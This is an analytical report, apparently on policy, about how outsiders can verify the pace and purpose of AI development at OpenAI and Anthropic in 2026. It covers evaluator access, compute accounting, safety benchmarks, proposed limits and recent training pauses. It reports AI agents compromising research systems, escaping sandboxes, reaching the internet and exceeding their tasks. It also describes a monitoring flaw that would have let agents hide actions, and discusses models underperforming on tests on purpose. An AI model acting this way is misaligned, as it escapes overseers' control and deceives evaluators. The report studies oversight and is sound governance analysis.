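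Inside access seems to have made a real difference in judging whether the pace had accelerated. As thezvi points out, someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could have argued that the pace hadn't changed, apart from one jump with Mythos. The unreleased models made that argument much harder to defend. The METR team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration.

#### What the review showed about the use of models

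METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed, with considerable uncertainty, that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that researchers mostly used the models as assistants and had not handed whole projects over to them. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR gave these answers very little weight because people had put little effort into them and faster individuals don't speed up a whole company by the same factor.

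Staff were using some models that had never been released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended in July, August to September, and September to October respectively. METR's evidence indicates that unreleased models were helping to develop other models. An outsider who knew only that Anthropic hadn't released them might have taken them for experiments or test subjects.

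That is evidence about what the models were used for once they existed. It doesn't show why Anthropic trained each of them, and METR published no figures for how much AI contributed to individual stages of training. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, which would have been the part of the review closest to the question of purpose. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. The decision might have had an innocent explanation, such as a lack of time or good data, but outsiders can't cite METR's review as support for any claim about how much of the company's compute serves safety.

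#### What the public didn't get to see

Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that there were redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but readers can't check most of the reasons for them.

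Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the very risks that worried METR. This argument is plausible for research methods but less convincing for a figure such as the share of compute spent on safety, from which a competitor would learn little about how to build a better model.

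### The embedded evaluators

Anthropic also says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it will embed evaluators from several independent organisations on a more permanent basis and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. The evaluators are to verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as the three that Anthropic proposes there: the share of AI research that AI does itself, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute.

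METR's review didn't fulfil this promise, since McCandlish described it as separate work that began well before. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* summarises the terms for METR's embedded team, which came in October. Six METR employees get access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic's staff may share anything with them except user data, legal information and the architecture of the models. METR can publish its analysis of risks, incidents and practices without Anthropic's permission, but Anthropic can demand redactions in narrow, predefined categories.

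On paper, the redaction terms are clearly better than those of the earlier review, which let Anthropic remove anything non-public. METR could publish what it finds about compute allocation if that isn't in one of the predefined categories. Excluding model architecture probably matters little for determining a run's purpose. Excluding user data could matter more, because an evaluator may need to see whose documents the model was processing to tell whether a "test" is really work for a customer. Executives might also have discussed the reason for a pause in legal files.

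Anthropic has approached other evaluators, including Accenture, SecureBio, Faculty and Hugging Face. According to Punto Informatico, the company will sort them into three tiers by how much access they receive and whether they need permission to publish. Readers of a favourable report would therefore need to know which tier its author was in.

OpenAI has also said it will let third parties evaluate its models. That could mean any level of access, including the lowest, so its value depends on terms like those Anthropic has set out for METR. OpenAI has already let outsiders in for particular tasks. METR investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks inside the company testing the system that monitors its internal agents. Bot Mutiny notes that they found vulnerabilities in the system as it existed up to July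 21. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected systems in use, but METR hasn't verified this. The exercise showed outsiders one safeguard at one point in time, whereas an embedded team could have checked later whether the fixes worked.

### Assessing a run while it is under way

A third party could also assess a single training run from start to finish. If developers had to document the safety of each frontier RL run, as OpenAI has proposed, the assessor could compare the documents with the run's data, reward code and budget.

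For the hypothetical company, the assessor might begin by recording the run's stated purpose and expected size, the team that will receive the results, and the plans for the weights. Suppose that a month later most of the reward tasks have changed from honesty tests to programming. The assessor would ask why, and the company would have to explain the change while the people who made it still remembered their reasons. For some months after the run, the assessor would track who used the weights. This procedure would catch a change of purpose that a review at the end could easily miss, though it can't reveal a motive that nobody wrote down.

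To trace a model's weights, the assessor needs good records of what the chips did. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company keep a database of all its computing, with the chip-hours, type of work, user, model and data for every entry. The company would then classify the work as capabilities or non-capabilities and publish the totals. In the paper's two sample disclosures, capabilities research takes 66% of a company's compute in normal times. When the company has agreed to slow down, capabilities research takes 20% and 51% goes to customers.

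An auditor would learn far more about purpose from such a database than from a power meter, but would still need to check the labels. In Dean and Larsen's example, one entry of 12,400 chip-hours has the type "R&D" and lists two sources, a program named for evaluations and a collection of RL environments. The job could be a safety test or the training of a more capable model. To find out, an auditor would have to open the files, check whether the job changed any weights and perhaps talk to the person who ran it.

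Dean and Larsen consider the basic version too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under great pressure to cheat. They argue that further auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure. If that is an error in a company's total compute, it would leave ample room for undeclared post-training, as the 5% remainder did in the earlier compute accounting example. They also suggest using the database to verify deployment lags, such as a rule that staff wait 14 days before using a new model for research. Compliance with such a rule would be much easier to check, because a single logged research job using the model within the 14 days would disprove it.

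### What employees know

Written records are rarely clear on their own, so evaluators also have to talk to staff. Whom they interview matters as much as what they ask. A safety researcher may describe a run as a study of dangerous behaviour without knowing that a product team has asked for the weights. The engineer who reduces the cost of serving the model, or the manager who books chips for customers, could know more about the commercial plans for it than the head of safety. Evaluators who can choose whom to interview are therefore better placed than those who meet only the people the company selects. They can also ask two teams separately about the same run and check whether their accounts agree.

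Even sincere answers can be poor evidence. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied partly on a survey of its staff. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) responded by citing the organization's own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Answers to factual questions, such as "who asked for this checkpoint?", should be more reliable than answers about how much a model helps or what the company intends.

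Unlike an interviewee, a whistleblower can speak outside the scope the company sets. An employee could reveal a training run that no evaluator knew about, or a check that management had cancelled. Whistleblowers are therefore especially useful for finding omissions, the main weakness of records that a company chooses to share. But an employee usually sees only part of a project, and may misunderstand it or have a grievance. A disclosure deserves more weight if it comes with dated documents or leads an evaluator to a record that the company can't easily explain away.

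Whistleblower protections in California and Illinois mostly do not cover the people most likely to know that a "research" model is about to become a product, such as those who plan prices and capacity. Even a protected employee might have no violation to report if the run was harmless.

### Independence and secrecy

People usually worry that company-approved evaluators will be lenient. Money is the most obvious reason, but METR has a fairly good answer to that concern. METR's *Featured Research* states that the organisation accepts no payment for its evaluations, although developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and tokens (credits for using a model). Scripps News reports that donations fund METR. A few weeks of free tokens seem unlikely to make an evaluator lenient.

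Evaluators' careers are harder to separate from the developers they evaluate, because few people have the skills for this work and developers want to hire them. One member of METR's team had discussed a job at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

Access is probably the stronger source of pressure. A company can choose not to invite a critical evaluator back, and METR acknowledged that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies. METR's record suggests that it hasn't yet given in to this pressure. It published the finding that Anthropic's research had accelerated while the company's chief executive was calling for a slower pace, and it disagreed with Anthropic about the early-warning threshold as the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. The disagreement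 was less convenient for Anthropic than the finding of rapid progress, which may have pleased some investors.

An independent evaluator can still examine only what the company shows it. METR's freedom to reach its own conclusions made no difference to the compute check, because Anthropic dropped the subject before METR reached any. For claims about purpose, control over the scope of a review is more worrying than control over its wording, because readers can see a redaction and ask about it, but they will usually not learn about a topic the company ruled out before the review began.

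Contracts can deal with some of this. A contract could set out an agreed list of questions in advance, let the evaluator publish it, and require the company to explain publicly whenever it withdraws a question. Having several evaluators would make it harder to punish a critical one, provided they don't all depend on the same company's goodwill. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 go further because developers can't decline them.

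Information withheld from the public can still be shown to others in confidence. thezvi supports a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let legislators read the full report without giving it to competitors. A regulator or a second evaluator with the same access as METR could also check METR's reasoning in confidence. Until someone does, the public must rely on METR's account of what the redacted evidence showed, and on Anthropic's alone for how compute is divided between safety and capabilities.

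## Whether safety work can be separated from capability work

For METR to have finished checking how Anthropic divides its compute between safety and capabilities, someone would have had to decide which experiments counted as safety research. This is often difficult because a method that makes a model safer can also make it more useful, and a thorough test for danger may involve making the model more dangerous. Researchers have measured part of this overlap, and several groups have proposed rules that try to work around it.

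### Which safety tests track general ability

Companies often support claims of safety progress with scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether these scores measured anything beyond general ability. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting ordinary capability gains as safety progress.

Ren and colleagues first scored 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They then used a statistical method called principal component analysis to find the single weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and each model's value on it became its capabilities score. Finally, they ranked the models by capabilities score and compared that ranking with the models' ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation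 of 100% means the rankings are identical, 0% that they are unrelated, and −100% that one is the reverse of the other.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation, as scored by a language model | 78.7% |
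| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Which of two answers users prefer | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Unequal treatment of groups in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Biased guesses when the facts are missing | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Repeating the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |

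The average correlation between two capability tests was 67.5%, so TruthfulQA correlated more closely with general ability than capability tests typically did with each other. A company could train a larger model, change nothing else, and accurately report a better "truthfulness" score. More capable models did worse on sycophancy, so a company that reported an improvement there couldn't have got it from scale alone.

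QuALITY and GPQA are on the list because researchers use them to study scalable oversight, which means supervising models whose work people can't easily check. Ren and colleagues regard both as capability tests.

Two measures of the same property can also differ widely in how closely they track accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. One common measure of calibration, the root mean squared calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1% with accuracy in language models. Another, the Brier score, had a correlation of 95.5%, because it also rewards a model for getting the answer right. A company could therefore present a better Brier score as progress on calibration when the improvement was mostly in accuracy.

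Ren and colleagues found it hard to predict from a benchmark's description whether it would track capability. They recommend that the creators of every new safety benchmark publish its correlation with capability. They also found that warnings from a benchmark's creators have little effect. For example, BBQ includes questions that supply all the necessary facts, which its creators meant only as a comparison for the ambiguous questions. Scores on the comparison questions have a 76.8% correlation with capability, but Google DeepMind reported them as evidence of safety.

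These correlations describe the tests, not every piece of research that uses them. If a developer found a way to make a model repeat fewer misconceptions without making it more capable in general, TruthfulQA could measure a real safety gain. A more capable model may also be safer in some respects because it makes fewer careless mistakes, though it could do more harm if misused. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good. The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

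Ren and several colleagues followed their own advice in 2025 with MASK, a benchmark that tries to separate honesty from accuracy. It compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer when the prompt gives it a reason to lie. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. An outsider could similarly check a developer's claim that a run was safety research by comparing the resulting model with another of equal general ability. If the new model were no safer than the other, any improvement in its safety scores would be weak evidence that the run was safety research.

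### A safety test that raises capability

In August 2025, OpenAI published *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a study of the worst harm that someone could do with gpt-oss, a model whose weights it was making public. Once the weights are public, anyone with enough chips can train the model further, and the developer can't take it back. Testing the model only as released would therefore have underestimated the danger, so OpenAI's researchers did the further training themselves. They used reinforcement learning to make the model as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with other models on tests of dangerous ability.

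The altered model still did worse than o3, an OpenAI model with private weights that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. It might have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

OpenAI's stated reason for this training was safety, and the published results support that. But the training was meant to raise dangerous capabilities, and the results also informed OpenAI's deployment decision. A rule against all training that raises dangerous capabilities would have prohibited the study, and OpenAI would have had weaker evidence for that decision.

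When testers train a model to hack so they can measure how dangerous it could become, a half-hearted attempt would be worse than no test if it convinced people that the model was safe. Trying harder gives the testers a better estimate but also leaves them with a more dangerous model. To tell this work from the development of a hacking product, an outsider would have to look at who can use the altered weights, whether the company deletes them, and whether the results can still change the release decision.

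### An alignment method that made chatbots sellable

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) began as a way to train AI systems on goals that are easier to recognise than to write down. People pick the better of two answers from a model. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. Developers can use this method to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, follow instructions and admit mistakes.

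The same method, RLHF, made language models much easier to sell. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has described it as the step that turns a pretrained model into a usable assistant, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says there is evidence that AI models discover novel insights*. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many.

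Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is safety research or capability research. People who call it safety research distinguish what a model can do from how well people can direct it. They argue that a powerful system nobody can direct is dangerous. Ren and colleagues set out the opposing view, that companies have reduced human values to business preferences about summaries and computer code. People prefer smarter models, so training a model to please them is partly training it to be smarter. Benchmark results partly support this objection, since MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena both measure human preferences and track capability. But they don't show that RLHF has no safety value, because neither benchmark tests whether a model refuses to help with a crime.

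Some work is still easy to label. Making a model cheaper to run for customers is deployment preparation. Ren and colleagues cite methods that made models more robust without necessarily making them more capable. In many cases, though, the label depends on who uses the result. Suppose a company trains a model to find subtle errors in computer code. The safety team can use it to check whether another model has inserted a hidden flaw, and the research team can use it to score attempts in an RL run that trains a model to write better code.

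### Limits that ignore purpose

In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, predicts that a regulator would find it very difficult to draw the line between safety and capability research, because companies know more than the regulator and most research is probably a mixture of both. The paper sets out several options for "pacing" automated AI development within the United States. It was published about a week after a July 2026 open letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for such pacing.

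A limit on all training and experiments, whatever their purpose, avoids having to separate safety work from capability work. In the most extreme version, the government would require companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers, leaving none for training or experiments. A less extreme rule would require 70%, so a company with 10,000 chips could use at most 3,000 for everything else. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could impose such limits with little preparation. They would apply equally to all companies, so an official couldn't easily use them to punish a disfavoured one. Bribery would also be easier to detect than under a rule that relies on an expert's opinion, because whether a company used the chips to serve customers is a question of fact.

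A government can also limit the size of training runs. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would set thresholds in FLOP. Its supporters fear that nobody could control a system far more capable than people. If they are right, such a system would be dangerous even if a company had good reasons for building it, and exempting safety research from the limits would be a mistake.

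Even these rules require some judgement about purpose. An inspector who enforces the customer share has to decide who is a customer. If an outside firm rents the model, uses it to produce training data and sells the data back, the developer is doing capability research through the service it sells to customers. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on anything produced by customers' use, and that auditors inside the company check both promises. A developer could still prepare large amounts of data before the limit began, and its staff could keep finding ways to run models more efficiently, which would leave it better placed when training resumed.

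Besides limiting the size of training runs, the draft treaty would prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer, because better methods can achieve the same results with less computation. Its enforcers would have to read research and judge where it leads, which is much of the judgement that the limit on size was meant to avoid.

Limits that apply regardless of a training run's purpose also stop useful safety work. A company that had to use all its chips to serve customers couldn't carry out a study like the one on gpt-oss, or train a better monitor for the models those customers were using. Partly for this reason, the AI Futures Project treats a limit this strict as a stopgap.

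### Reserving computing power for safety

A government could limit research and also reserve part of it for safety. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research. A company with 10,000 chips would use at least 7,000 for customers and at least 2,500 for safety, leaving at most 500 for capability research. It would keep most of its income, and safety researchers would get far more computing power than they could expect if they competed with product teams for it.

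A quota that reserves compute for safety research gives companies a reason to relabel capability research as safety research. The AI Futures Project proposes to remove that reason by making companies publish the code and results of everything they do with the reserved compute. A company that secretly used the quota to improve its models would pay for the computation and then have to share the benefits with every competitor. Auditors would mainly check that the company had published the work, which is easier than judging what the work was for.

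Full publication would make some safety research less useful. A company wouldn't want to run its newest model or its best training code in an experiment that competitors could copy, so its researchers might study older systems with different weaknesses. The AI Futures Project would therefore let companies keep details of a model's architecture secret. Researchers could ask auditors to approve other redactions, but the auditors would insist that any advance in capabilities be published. The auditors would have to recognise such an advance, so in disputed cases they would again have to judge what the research was for.

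The gpt-oss study suggests another exception. Publishing the code, data and finished weights from a run designed to produce the most dangerous possible model would give that model to attackers. The auditors would have to let companies keep this kind of work secret, even though it is the safety work that most resembles capability research, so a company that wanted to hide a hacking product in its safety quota would probably describe it as a worst-case test.

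The AI Futures Project's forecast supposes that the 25% of compute set aside for safety would advance capabilities as much as another 5% openly spent on them. In the example above, the company would have 500 chips for capability research but would progress as if it had 1,000. The group would therefore start with a safety share of about 5%, small enough to do little harm if companies misused all of it, and raise it once the rules on publication seemed to work. It considers a second version competitive with this one. In that version, the work stays private and auditors estimate how much each company's own models would gain from it. This would protect more secrets but depend heavily on how well the auditors understood research they hadn't done.

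The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, also proposes moving resources towards safety and customers, but through incentives rather than fixed minimums. The government would first identify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. The incentives would apply only to companies that exceeded a threshold, encouraging them to shift chips and staff from that research to customer service, new applications or safety. Safety here includes protecting society against misuse as well as making the models safer.

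The institute thinks this would let AI improve much faster than it does today, while more people benefited from existing models. It warns that if governments have no such plan when a danger becomes obvious, public pressure could push them into cruder measures, such as the proposed ban on new data centres. People who doubt that automated research will become dangerous lose little by agreeing to the plan, since the thresholds might never be reached.

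However, the incentives would give companies a reason to seek favorable labels for their projects. If the government rewarded research that makes automation safer, a company could seek the reward for a project that mostly made automation more reliable, and the two kinds of work might be hard to tell apart. "New applications" is also a broad category. Training a model to predict protein shapes would clearly belong in it, but training one to design computer chips could advance AI research itself. The institute has proposed principles for choosing measures, not detailed definitions, so it is too early to say how officials would decide such cases.

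### Limits on what a model can do

Other proposals regulate the model itself. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) already does this within the company. It tracks dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and defines "High" and "Critical" levels that don't depend on why OpenAI built the model. OpenAI says it won't deploy a system at the High level without sufficient safeguards, and that a system at the Critical level needs them during development too.

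The AI Futures Project suggests limiting how capable the models that companies use to automate research can be or, more simply, making staff wait before they use a new model for that purpose. Auditors would have to examine what a model was doing to decide whether it was assisting AI research. The group would like to exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if companies could exploit them too easily.

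#### A limit based on prediction error

On November 22, 2026, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a measure that all developers could share. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity measures how poorly it predicts the tokens that actually follow. OpenAI reports its logarithm:

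log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

where p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first actual token, p₂ the probability for the second, and so on. If a model gives the correct token a probability of 50% and then 25%, its log-perplexity is about 1.04. A lower number means better predictions.

The table gives scores on OpenAI's main evaluation set, company code that it kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The descriptions come from Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The middle column converts each score into the typical (geometric average) probability of the correct token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as in the formula.

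| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI observed or expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 could make productive use of step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | A later model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | New abilities that OpenAI can't yet name and may not be testing for |

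Small changes in the score have accompanied large changes in what models can do. Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, so a limit on prediction would apply before anyone knew which ability to test for. He wants developers to agree not to go past a first limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to current monitoring of models' written reasoning. Developers would then agree on further limits. He named neither the first limit nor a starting date, Rosario (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*.

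Unlike a FLOP count, the measure also reflects improvements in training methods. The blogger Zvi reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, called it a much better basis for pacing than compute alone for this reason. Companies can sometimes compare their results too. Microsoft reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol base model. The scores are comparable because Microsoft divides text into tokens the same way as OpenAI, and OpenAI let it use the same evaluation data.

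Without those conditions, a comparison can mislead. Shorter tokens are usually easier to predict, so a company that divides text more finely can get a lower error per token without having a better model. Microsoft suggests measuring the error per byte of text instead, which would correct for this. Developers would still need a common set of test data that none of them had trained on.

A more serious weakness is that perplexity mostly measures pretraining. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* lists this among the problems Pachocki describes, and gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. Zvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although they were almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed nearly all the progress OpenAI made in that time. The limit would need the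 other measurements that Pachocki proposes combining with perplexity.

A company could exploit this gap by stopping pretraining just short of the limit and continuing with RL. It could also train on less material resembling the test data. If the test consisted of company code, a model that had seen little code might stay within the limit while becoming very capable in biology. Unlike most benchmarks, where companies have a reason to inflate a model's score, a limit gives them a reason to make the model look weaker than it is.

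A developer might also be tempted to train a model to underperform deliberately on tests of particular abilities. The AI Futures Project suggests that auditors check the company's own work for signs of this. They would also train the model further on AI research tasks to see whether hidden ability appears. This training is another safety test that raises capability, so the regulator would need to exempt its own auditors.

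Under Pachocki's proposal, no one needs to know a company's motive to establish that a model has crossed the limit. Purpose matters when a company asks to cross it for research. A safety team might argue that it can't develop a monitor for stronger models without a stronger model to study. Refusing the request might delay the milestone that would lift the limit. If developers agreed, they would have to find out whether the model was really for study. They would also have to judge whether a proposed monitor was a real advance in safety or worked better only because a more capable model was doing the monitoring.

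#### Safety cases and a limit on risk

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for its developer's planned use. The AI Futures Project thinks a limit on risk, enforced by independent assessors who examine safety cases, would be the best of its options if the government could run it well. The assessors would have access similar to employees', and each would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period would lead to an irreversible catastrophe. The government would combine the estimates and require the company to stay below the limit.

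The AI Futures Project gives the example of a risk limit of roughly 1% per month for each of three companies. Those risks would add up to about 42% over 18 months, the time the group assumes AI would need, at full speed, to go from automating all programming to outperforming top experts at almost everything. A longer transition would require a lower monthly limit to keep the total the same. The group calls the figure enormously high and contrasts it with the US aviation standard of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. It chose the figure because it estimates that continuing at full speed would carry a 75% risk, and that the United States could reduce this only to about 40% while staying ahead of China. These estimates are highly uncertain, and the group presents them as an illustration.

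Its argument for this approach is that the pace of progress matters only because of the danger. A fixed share of compute slows companies most while their models are still relatively weak, when extra time is worth less. Under a risk limit, a company could go faster whenever it had strong evidence of safety. Unlike a quota for customer service, the limit would also give it a reason to adopt a safer but more expensive design, or to withdraw a model that staff had caught trying to influence the training of its successor.

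The evidence for such numbers is weak, however, and a company would have an incentive to press assessors for a low one. The AI Futures Project warns that a badly run system could replace cruder rules that are harder to manipulate. It also warns that a government could use the system to punish a company it disliked, since nobody could prove that an assessor's judgement was biased. A limit on near-term risk might also have little effect on research that would produce useful results only years later.

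A risk limit depends partly on a company's intentions, even though it focuses on danger. Assessors have to forecast what the company will do over the coming months, because the same model carries a different risk if ten people study it in isolation than if thousands of copies help design the next model. This makes the company's plans part of the safety case. The company could win approval for a narrow study and expand the work later, so assessors would have to check what it did against the plan they approved.

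## The pauses and delays of 2026, and what outsiders could confirm

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced several pauses and delays in training, citing safety or security. The table lists five of them, along with a waiting period that Anthropic is trying out. The companies are the only public source for nearly every date.

| Measure | Dates | Stated purpose | What continued | Best evidence beyond the announcement | Record that would settle the claim |
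|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause of RL on models "intended for deployment" | Two weeks between July 20 and August 18 | Securing research systems and extending monitoring | Other research, smaller runs, safety tests | OpenAI's later figures on chip use | Logs of each RL run, with its model and stated use |
| OpenAI's hold on its largest planned RL run | Until August 28 | Gathering evidence of alignment and securing the training environment | Smaller runs and evaluations | None | The original schedule and the approval to restart |
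| OpenAI's pause for its most capable models | About September 20 to October 1 | Repairing defences after a model reached the internet | Attacks by AI agents on OpenAI's own defences | None on whether the work stopped | Logs of every job that used these models |
| Anthropic's pause of higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks in summer | Preventing further access to outside systems | RL on other tasks | Share prospectus | Dated lists of the environments in each run |
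| Anthropic's delay of pretraining | From November to January or later | Protecting the weights and improving alignment | Other research and product releases | Share prospectus | Schedules and chip reservations from before the decision |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Announced November 30 | Slowing the use of new models to build better ones | Safety, security and alignment work | None | Logs of every job that used the new model |

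### OpenAI's August pause

On July 20, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research systems and shut down the service in which models ran code during training. It later restored the service with tighter restrictions. On August 7, it found preliminary evidence that its next major model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, so it required Astra to run on more secure systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), this may have been the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber risks.

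OpenAI gave a fuller account on August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused RL for two weeks on "our latest models intended for deployment" while it secured its research systems and extended its monitoring. The scope of the pause therefore depended on what OpenAI planned to do with a model. OpenAI could have continued RL on an equally capable model that staff regarded as a research project, and its statement would still have been true. Smaller training runs and evaluations did continue, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also reports.

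Some RL on Astra also continued. In *Research acceleration*, published on September 6, 2026, OpenAI wrote that most of the Astra-class RL between July 20 and August 6, measured by chips used, was intended to test safety and security improvements. A power sensor on those chips would have detected RL but not its purpose, which a verifier would have needed to know to tell whether a run broke the pause. OpenAI didn't describe the purpose of the remaining RL, which could have been a large minority of the total.

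The same post shows that in the week after the restrictions of August 7, the computation for Astra-class RL fell by another 59.2%, while RL on other models rose by 17.2% and made up for about 85% of the fall. Suppose Astra-class RL had been using 100 units. It would have dropped to about 41, while the other models rose from roughly 293 to 343. The total would have fallen from about 393 units to 384, or by 2%. A meter on the building would have shown almost no change, although OpenAI had sharply restricted its most advanced model.

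Nobody outside OpenAI has checked these figures, but they are more believable than most company statistics because they make the restrictions look like less of a sacrifice. OpenAI concluded that researchers will find other uses for chips when new controls stop them from using a particular model.

OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new secure systems first, so a team might have been able to restart its Astra experiments sooner by describing its project as safety research. There is no public evidence that any team mislabelled its work for this reason, but an evaluator checking the pause would have had to look for mislabelling.

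OpenAI wouldn't say when the slowdown had begun or when work would return to its normal pace, according to a Guardian report summarised in The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*. The hold on its largest planned RL run lasted longer than the two-week pause because OpenAI wanted to study the model's behaviour and test its safeguards in smaller runs first. It restarted the large run on August 28 but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. An outsider would need the large run's original planned start date to judge whether safety had delayed it. They would also need the written conditions for restarting it to judge whether OpenAI had met its own standard.

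There is some evidence that the security work took substantial resources. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had paused 25% of its production engineering projects and moved the engineers to security. The new monitoring also uses about 20% as much computation as the inference it covers. A company that only wanted good publicity would have had little reason to delay its own products. However, both figures come from OpenAI, and a company that had just lost control of its agents would also have needed better security for commercial reasons.

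### OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models after one of its models reached the live internet in September. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* calls this the company's second pause in three months. The article adds that OpenAI's agents had recently gone beyond their tasks while collecting data from US government websites.

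This pause should have been easier to verify than the one in August. It covered evaluation as well as training, so nobody had to decide whether a run was for product development or safety testing. A verifier with access to the right logs could have looked for any job that used the paused models with tools.

The pause still had an exception, at least in practice. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI used teams of AI agents to attack its own defences during the pause, and that the agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. If those agents ran on the paused models, the logs would have shown the activity that OpenAI said it had stopped, and the verifier would have needed to confirm that the jobs were part of the security test.

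The Tribune quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed RL and internal inference on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, so the pause began around September 20. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the model's internet access to September 2. If that date is right, OpenAI waited more than two weeks before pausing, but the "2" could be a misprint for "20".

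The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the restart on October 23. For three weeks, then, an outsider relying on the September announcement could have believed the pause was still in force. A competitor that had paused in response would have been pausing alone. OpenAI could have prevented this by promising to announce the end of the pause within a day or two.

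METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. These findings make OpenAI's stated reason for improving its defences more credible, but they aren't evidence that training stopped in September.

### Anthropic's higher-risk RL environments

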